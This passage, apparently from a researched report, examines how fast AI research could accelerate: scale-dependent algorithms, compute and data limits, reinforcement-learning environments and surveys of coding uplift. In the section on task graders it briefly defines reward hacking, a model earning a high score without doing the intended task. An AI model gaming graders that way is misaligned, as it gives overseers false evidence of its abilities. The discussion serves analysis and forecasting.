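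The other scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and the training text 1.9 times as long. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow about equally. Following Kaplan's rule wastes little compute on small runs and more on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published scaling laws, without an experiment, and they don't know how many developers had followed the rule.

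They estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers produced a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain and everything else a 2.6-fold gain. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared in logarithms, and on that measure the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

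The total is very uncertain. The experiments ran for three days on eight older chips, and the results for 2023 extrapolate across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Varying the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to a quarter gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the progress is more certain, because it holds throughout that range.

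Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that the study by Gundlach and colleagues may even understate the role of scale. They treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but later work estimates the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold on fairly large runs and finds that it increases with compute.

If gains depend on scale, there is also no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its design. The model's algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not grow at all, assuming the mixture-of-experts gain is constant.

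### Discovering an improvement and benefiting from it

A shortage of compute could hold back scale-dependent improvements because researchers might need a large experiment to recognise a good idea, or might recognise it but lack the compute to gain much from it.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues that useful improvements can be hard to recognize without a lot of compute. Drawing on published work and their own tests with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they sorted improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. In the tests, three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by about 3.5-fold. They classed the transformer as an improvement that depends on a lot of compute, and estimated its saving at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.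 In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an essay about the study, co-author Josephson concludes that the most valuable advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

The study's example is multi-query attention. A transformer stores information about the text it has already processed, and multi-query attention shrinks this store by letting parts of the network share it. When a Google researcher introduced the method in 2019, people tested it mainly on small models that had enough memory without it, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. In the XLab test, it did not reduce training compute.

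A commenter on the repost of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that multi-query attention is meant to make finished models cheaper to run, a benefit the study did not measure. Researchers could also have predicted the benefit for large models by calculating how much memory those models would need. Multi-query attention was the only scale-dependent improvement the study tested, so the experiments provide very little evidence about whether such improvements are hard to find.

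The same reader noted that researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention with around 10^19 operations or fewer, about seven orders of magnitude less than the leading training runs of 2025. An improvement that works much better at large scale can still be easy to spot at small scale if its benefit grows predictably. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Josephson replied to a similar argument from Tom Davidson by saying that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is a lot of compute by past standards.

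The reader's argument about small-scale discovery seems to hold for the best-known advances. These may be unrepresentative, because big improvements are easier to notice than small ones, and the methods that companies keep secret may be less predictable. A developer also needs enough compute to benefit from what is discovered at small scale. Another commenter pointed out that if most breakthroughs bring larger gains at larger scales, growing training runs have helped to sustain the pace of progress, and returns would diminish much faster for a developer with fixed compute.

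### If training compute stopped growing

An extreme model shows how serious this could be. Suppose that the usual formula, algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, is wrong and capability instead follows

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller, with both measured on a suitable scale. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. If both triple, C rises to 900, exactly as under the usual formula. If only A triples, the usual formula gives 300, but here C remains 100. Better algorithms achieve nothing until training compute catches up, which makes training compute the binding constraint in the strict sense. However brilliant automated researchers were, their discoveries could not make the next generation of models more capable, and the loop of AI improving AI would stop.

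Gundlach and colleagues' results don't require a limit this severe. The transformer gave about a 77-fold efficiency gain at 2017 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the gain from the two scale-dependent changes by 2023. A new design of similar importance would presumably help at today's scale too. GPT-5 also fits the extreme model poorly, because it improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run.

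If the past is a guide, freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress. Forethought used figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute with progress at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with growing compute, doubling roughly every 7 months, and 155-fold at constant compute, doubling roughly every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress at constant compute would be much slower without another change of that size.

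Slow algorithmic progress at small scale may be weak grounds for pessimism, because leading developers were not trying to improve small-scale training. They expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that suited large training runs. An idea that saved half the compute this year but would stop helping at next year's scale was of little use to them. If compute stopped growing, such ideas would become attractive, and researchers would look for them. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would also still be training at the largest scale they had reached, where they have had little time to explore, rather than training small models.

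DeepSeek is a partial test of whether algorithmic progress depends on more compute, since export controls limited its access to the best chips. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. So a company short of chips found large efficiency gains. However, Josephson judges that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, and the company could build on years of research by others with more compute.

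Ho is more doubtful about the reply and asks why, if large improvements that work without more compute are easy to find, nobody has found them already. Developers' focus on growth only partly explains this, because many university groups have never had more than a few chips and had good reason to look for such improvements. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year. Automated researchers might find what people have missed, and gains from better data or training environments may depend less on scale.

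Forethought adds that the evidence could even favour an explosion. If each new scale of training makes new improvements possible, the small number that mattered at small scale is weak evidence of how many are available at a much larger scale. This argument supports uncertainty about the future rate of progress more than it supports expecting a high rate.

### Why the record cannot separate the causes

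Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute grew together, so several explanations of past progress seem to fit equally well. Progress may have been steady because the number of researchers tripled. Experimental compute may instead have limited progress, while the extra researchers mostly waited for chips. Or a few old discoveries may have become more valuable as training runs grew, and neither researchers nor experiments contributed much of the measured gain.

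If AI multiplied cognitive labour on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up greatly under the first account, but would speed up little or even slow down under the others. More years of the same growth would not help researchers choose between these accounts, however accurately they measured each trend.

To separate the causes, one input has to change while the others stay fixed. Gundlach and colleagues did this for training compute by running the same algorithms at different scales, so their small experiments are informative despite the long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for efficiency estimates at several scales, and Ho suggests repeating the component tests with far more compute. A weaker test comes from Ho's observation in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This counts against the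 third account but doesn't distinguish between the first two, because companies were still adding both staff and experimental compute.

### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast assumes one of these accounts. In their main model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and it grows in step with training compute. As in the Jones model, steady progress requires steady growth in the input, here compute. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. The time horizon then also grows half as fast, so a doubling that took seven months would take 14.

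To apply the model, they reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 and added the company's own press-reported spending projections to 2030. On those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. They would reach 80 per cent seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

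Whitfill and colleagues checked one of the model's assumptions, that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. The assumption held fairly well across the Llama and Qwen families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, systems that can do week-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive seven years behind the trend instead of two.

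Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small largely because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year in their model, and automation could add cognitive labour far faster. By the same formula, labour would have to grow around sixfold a year to make up for the lost compute if labour's elasticity in research were two thirds, and around 40-fold a year if it were one third. Such growth is conceivable for a few years after full automation, but the main forecast excludes it by assumption. As they state, their model does not allow for a software intelligence explosion.

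Their model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but it has grown considerably faster since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up proportionally, something else has also contributed to progress, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay these milestones by less than they forecast.

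## Whether data is the real limit

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may come from better training data, since most estimates include its effects. If data accounts for most of that progress, the pace of automated AI research depends on whether AI can produce good data as easily as it produces code.

### How much of software progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data contributed far more to AI progress than better algorithms did over roughly the previous three years. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs much better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed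 at the abilities people test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. Some of the measured progress may therefore be a change in what models are good at. The comparison also doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 had more data, and Millidge admits to arguing from experience without detailed evidence.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely accepts the argument. Ho finds the case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, and thinks better data is the more natural explanation for a year when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho is not sure the argument fits these results.

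Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a student, Jerry Han, ran a version of this test for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, used the combinations to train small models, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

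| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute saved | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Data accounts for about two thirds of the separate gains from data and model, measured on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han describe these gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the savings in compute are not independent, since the combined saving is 15-fold and independent savings would multiply to 44-fold. A developer that already has one improvement seems to save much less compute by adding the other.

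The result supports Millidge, but only for pretraining at a very small scale. The largest runs used about 1/30,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Small models have little spare capacity, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Much research on model design has also gone into keeping very large runs stable, a benefit this test does not measure. The ranking of the datasets depends on the benchmarks too. The Pile, a collection rich in code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older and smaller set of ordinary web pages, probably because few of the questions covered those subjects.

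### Web text and synthetic text

Developers obtain different kinds of data in very different ways. People write web text for their own purposes, and developers pay to collect, filter and test it. In 2019 a typical public collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 researchers were scraping the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

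Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 (*Ryan Greenblatt*), would call that an algorithmic improvement, because researchers achieved it with some chips and a lot of tedious work, without extra writing from experts. Automated researchers could do the same work by filtering the text in many ways, training a small model on each version and comparing the results. This kind of progress needs cognitive labour and experimental compute, like most other AI research. It can't continue indefinitely, though, since most of the collections in Patel and Han's test are selections from the same web archive. Very strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality.

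Models write synthetic text, so producing it mainly requires compute to run them. A trailing developer can catch up cheaply by distilling a stronger model, but the leader has no stronger model to distill. Ho also points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without raising the best that a given amount of compute can achieve.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit in *LegoEnv*. They collected successful solutions to simulated office tasks from a model that scored 37.6 per cent on a separate test of such work, and trained two weaker models on them. One rose from 3.2 to 23.2 per cent and the other from 16.0 to 32.0 per cent, but both remained below their teacher. To surpass its teacher, a model needs information that the teacher's answers lack, such as a reliable check on which attempts succeeded.

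### Tasks with automatic graders

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. Developers place a model in an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website, and give it a task. An automatic grader scores many attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Specialist start-ups, older data-labelling companies and the developers' own staff build these environments.

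Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026 and heard that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* (2026), a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

Labour makes up much of the cost. At Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks to AI developers, one engineer typically spends about a week on each task. At the company's advertised salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, that comes to $6,000 to $8,000 in pay per task. Coding agents already write most of the code, and the engineer spends most of the time on the grader, which has to be fair, give consistent scores and resist reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

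Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), all members of the company, argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* that automating the profession is mainly a data problem. Internet text was enough to teach models language, but it contains too little of engineers' daily work. In their view, models should first learn from records of professionals at work and then practise in realistic environments. The environments of 2025 were too limited for this. They often lacked internet access and basic features of common software, and rarely involved more than two collaborators. Models trained in them gained narrow skills that didn't generalise. Erdil and colleagues expect richer and more varied environments to produce more general skills, much as larger text collections did in pretraining.

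Grading is the difficult part of this plan. A grader can easily run tests on code, but it is much harder to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) also argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a developer that saves money on a bad task wastes far more on compute. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, the task uses $480 of compute in one training run and $2,400 over five. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from cheaply generated ones. In early 2026 most prices were still lower than that. Erdil and his coauthors sell the product that they say is scarce, but Barber and Denain's interviewees, some of whom buy environments, agreed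 that quality is hard to maintain as production grows.

### Whether AI can build the environments

Greenblatt doubts that human experts are the limit. Greenblatt thinks environments improved after 2024 mostly because developers learned which ones to build and used huge amounts of AI labour to build them, and guesses that without the last two doublings of expert-made data, AI would be only slightly worse at AI research. Patel countered with a news report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel then compared data to oil, which is a small share of GDP even though the economy would stop without it.

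Both points can be right. If spending shares reflect elasticities, a small increase in data would help little, even though losing most of it could be disastrous. The shares may also understate what data is worth, since one founder told Barber and Denain that the founder's company would sell more tasks if it could make them well enough. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data.

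*LegoEnv* offers more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues had AI agents assemble 5,465 environments from open-source software, public datasets and descriptions of real business procedures. In the main batch, a capable model failed all eight attempts in 28 per cent of the environments. Faults in the environment caused three quarters of those failures, usually because the grader required something that the instructions didn't mention. Mechanize warns its new engineers about this mistake. Agents then diagnosed and repaired the faults, which had 33 root causes, and the share of solvable environments rose from 71.6 to 88.3 per cent.

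The trained models gained less than these figures might suggest. Jiang and colleagues used the graders to train the model that had scored 37.6 per cent, and its score rose to 40.3 per cent. The model that wrote the graders scores only 32.3 per cent, so a weaker model may be able to help train a stronger one, but nearly all the comparisons behind this finding fall short of statistical significance. The score on outside tasks also stopped rising after about 40 training steps, while the reward on the training tasks kept rising. In a separate comparison, models trained on environments with real records and goals scored 30.3 per cent, against 28.0 per cent when a model had invented the records and 27.3 per cent when it had invented the goals.

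Other recent methods also reduce the human work. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automatically collects software tasks with working tests from real projects. *EnvHarness* (2026) varies existing environments while keeping their human-built graders. *AutoGym* (2026) fixes the valid solutions before building the task, so nobody has to work out the right answer afterwards. In *State2State* (2026), an agent explores a simulated world and then practises returning to situations it has found, with no human-designed tasks or graders. This works because a program can easily check whether the agent has reached a given situation, but there is no similarly simple test for whether software is well designed.

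### Compute, labour or time

A shortage of data is a shortage of compute when a developer could make more data by running models for longer. Models can generate solutions to mathematics and coding problems this way, because a program can check each attempt. Testing whether a task is usable also takes compute. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Generating data and testing tasks both use chips that could otherwise run experiments or AI researchers.

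The data shortage is a labour shortage when someone has to decide what counts as good work and write a grader for it. AI has begun to take over this job for tasks with definite answers, and as it does, compute replaces labour as the limit. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, but building and checking those environments would still require enough chips.

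Some data depends on time rather than on software or compute. For example, other engineers may have to work with a piece of software for months before it becomes clear whether a design decision made it hard to maintain. If a result takes six months to appear, a thousand AI systems can try a thousand designs at once, but they can learn from the outcomes only twice a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that economic growth driven by AI would generate more data. That would ease a shortage of data more than it would shorten the wait for results.

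Greenblatt responds that AI could learn to need fewer such records if developers trained it in many environments that reward picking up an unfamiliar job quickly. Greenblatt estimates that current models understand a large codebase after an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but then level off well below someone who has worked on it for two years.

### Fast progress in some places only

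AI can generate more of its own data in AI research than in most fields. For example, an agent can try to train a GPT-2-sized model faster on eight H100 chips, and a program can measure the speedup exactly. Developers can also plant a bug in training code and check whether the agent finds it. A Berkeley thesis, *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, makes a similar point about software in general, where actions take few resources and have immediate consequences.

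Training tends to improve what graders measure. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the largest gains came in fields with checkable answers. Training can also make other skills worse. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the two weaker models became five to eight percentage points worse at recognising when they should take no action, because every training task had required an action.

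A narrow acceleration of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe would therefore not necessarily spread to the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Those accelerate only if each improvement in algorithms raises them by nearly as much as the last, and a shortage of data could prevent that. If successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months, and raise AI's skill at negotiation by 8, 4 and 2 points, that skill improves at a constant two thirds of a point a month even though the doublings are getting faster.

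How wide the gap becomes depends on how well skills transfer. Greenblatt observes that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to check, and expects them to keep improving at it, though more slowly than in checkable fields. Patel doubts that practice on checkable tasks would teach an AI to run a company or persuade a president. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees found that training on mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to make, transfers less well than training on other tasks.

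Some parts of AI research are also hard to check. Greenblatt thinks decisions about very large experiments are the hardest to check, because a developer can run only a few. AI might become very good at small experiments and still lack the experience to judge what will work in the next major training run. Aiming for smaller final models would also help here, because AI would have more of these decisions to learn from.

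## How much faster coding speeds up research, by researchers' own accounts

AI has taken over coding more fully than any other part of AI research, so coding gives an early look at what happens when AI automates one kind of cognitive labour. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the strongest case that automating coding could be enough to drive progress. They argue that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They say Claude is now very good at that sort of work. Even if it never acquires research taste, they argue, people could spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest, and progress would still compound.

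Favaro and Clark concede a major point, that progress at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results. Faster coding improves the tools but does not supply more chips. For it to produce better models, the extra code has to matter, it has to lead to more research, and that research has to improve the models, with some of the gain lost at each step.

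### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in the years before 2025, when the figure was flat. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. Claude's share of the code is even weaker evidence of speed, because it could be just as high if engineers took as long to instruct and check Claude as they once took to type the code themselves.

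Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of research, because it would never have assigned someone to spend that long on them.

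Economists outside AI companies have measured how AI tools affect both the amount of code developers write and the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as much finished software.

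Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so the two are strong complements. AI research may lose less of the gain than commercial software, because a lot of research code serves one experiment and never needs a release or users. Merged code has also passed some review, unlike much of the code on GitHub. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

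Code that passes automatic tests isn't always worth keeping, either. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a standard coding benchmark.

Epoch AI measures coding output in hours of human work, a better unit than lines of code. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a small but growing share of cases, the changes one person contributed in a day would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. Wordy code does not inflate this measure as it does a line count, but the measure still captures effort rather than usefulness.

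### Amdahl's law

Suppose every extra line were as good as the old ones. Research would still not go eight times as fast, because researchers also read, plan, discuss and wait for results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only one part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding was half the work and is now eight times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole job could go at most twice as fast. If coding was only a third of the work, the limit would be 1.5 times as fast.

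This ceiling assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can partly avoid it by choosing projects that use more code. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours. The researcher could spend the time saved on more projects of the same kind, which gives the 1.8x speedup from Amdahl's law. Or they could keep coding for 20 hours a week and produce eight times as much code alongside the same amount of other work. They might test ten variants of an idea where they previously had time for one, or build a tool to inspect results that used to go unread.

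Whether the second option is better depends on how well code can substitute for other work. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, the second option multiplies the value of the week's output by the square root of eight, or 2.8, and the gain has no ceiling. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5, the ceiling is 4. This is twice the ceiling for labour and chips at the same elasticity, because researchers can move hours from coding to other tasks but cannot turn hours into chips. At an elasticity of zero, the ceiling is 2, as in Amdahl's law.

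### What the code implies about one researcher

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone give the company's individual researchers an uplift of more than 2. An uplift of 2 here means that AI helps as much as if every researcher worked twice as fast at everything, which is worth considerably more than having twice as many researchers.

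Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI doesn't speed up the other half, and that people divide their hours in whatever way produces the most research. The Cobb–Douglas version then gives 2.8. One might expect this result to depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which nobody knows, but it hardly changes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift for one researcher |
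|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

If code and other work are strong complements, researchers spend fewer hours coding and more on the rest of their research. Producing eight times the code in less time then requires an enormous productivity gain per hour of coding. If the two are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. These differences in hours and productivity almost cancel out when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

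The same reasoning rules out very strong complementarity. If other work were a strict limit, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however quickly it could be written. Kwa finds the row for 0.3 implausible too, because researchers would then spend only 3.5 per cent of their time coding.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the answers people gave him as reasonable. With a share of one third, the Cobb–Douglas uplift is exactly 2, and with a quarter it is 1.7. Anthropic's figure also covers everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, including people whose jobs are not research.

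The new lines also may not be equal to the old ones. AI may speed up routine code far more than high-stakes code, where mistakes are more serious. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code a much smaller speed-up, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In an early trial at METR, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

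Some code works but adds little to the research. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics to run one check. People may write such code because coding has become fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb–Douglas uplift would then be about 1.6. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

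### From one researcher to the whole company

To convert one researcher's uplift into uplift for the whole developer, Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for algorithmic research: labour speed-up to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Greenblatt also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Combining this with Kwa's Cobb–Douglas calculation gives the whole chain, with compute held fixed:

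| Treatment of the extra code | Useful code | One researcher | Algorithmic research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every line | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Allow for wordier code | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Also discount low-value code, as Rush suggests | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

The choice of ρ matters little for gains of this size. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithmic research 1.6 times as fast, instead of the 1.8 times in the first row.

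Chips matter a great deal even under this fairly optimistic formula. Kwa points out that compute has been tripling every year, which alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. A year of compute growth therefore contributes nearly as much as coding agents do in the first row, and more than they do in the other two.

Anthropic's estimate is lower than Kwa's. In the April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its technical staff reported a productivity uplift of around 4x, but it put the effect on overall progress below 2x. It gave compute as one reason, since researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

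That would imply an elasticity of about 0.19 if the elasticity were constant, and a fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast. This elasticity is within the wide range for labour implied by OpenAI's 2024 budget. But Greenblatt doubts Anthropic's estimate and thinks a roughly fivefold uplift would be enough to double the pace of progress.

### Asking researchers directly

METR (2026) ran the largest recent survey outside the companies, questioning 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. Respondents reported that AI made them about three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

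AI can speed up work much more than it increases the work's value, as a calculation in METR's notes on the survey shows. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Averaged over the week, that person appears to work 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth almost nothing. METR therefore asked respondents about value in three ways, including how long they would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them.

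The survey used the same wording for each date. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The direction of change is probably more reliable than any of these figures, but recollections are weaker evidence than answers collected at the time. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

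METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know from METR's earlier work that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so they may have answered more accurately or overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

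Anthropic's figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams, who compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI. Some of the gap between this and METR's results may be real, because most of METR's respondents had no access to that model. Anthropic has since said that the question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the work they took on just because AI made it easy. The company still thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4.

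Greenblatt thinks it was far lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before Anthropic explained the question, he distinguishes several possible meanings of a 4x uplift. One is that people would need four times as long to do their present tasks without AI. Another is that AI is as valuable to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The second claim is much stronger, because people with AI take on tasks that would not be worth doing without it.

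For the stronger meaning, Greenblatt guesses 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he has low confidence in both figures. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. Under his formula, an uplift of 1.55 would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar figure in February 2026, when he told Patel that coding models were speeding up the company's work by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent overall. He said this before the poll, so the model that staff were judging may have helped more than the ones he was describing.

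Greenblatt's figure is also a judgement, and he offers no measurement that would settle the disagreement. His argument for careful surveys is still persuasive. If he believed the uplift was really fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers would fall from five years to two and a half. He would survey the employees who best understand the different meanings of uplift rather than a random sample. METR recommends asking managers, who see the output of many people and have to decide what AI tools are worth.

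Claims about particular achievements are easier to check than a general sense of working faster. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

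### Feeling faster and being slower

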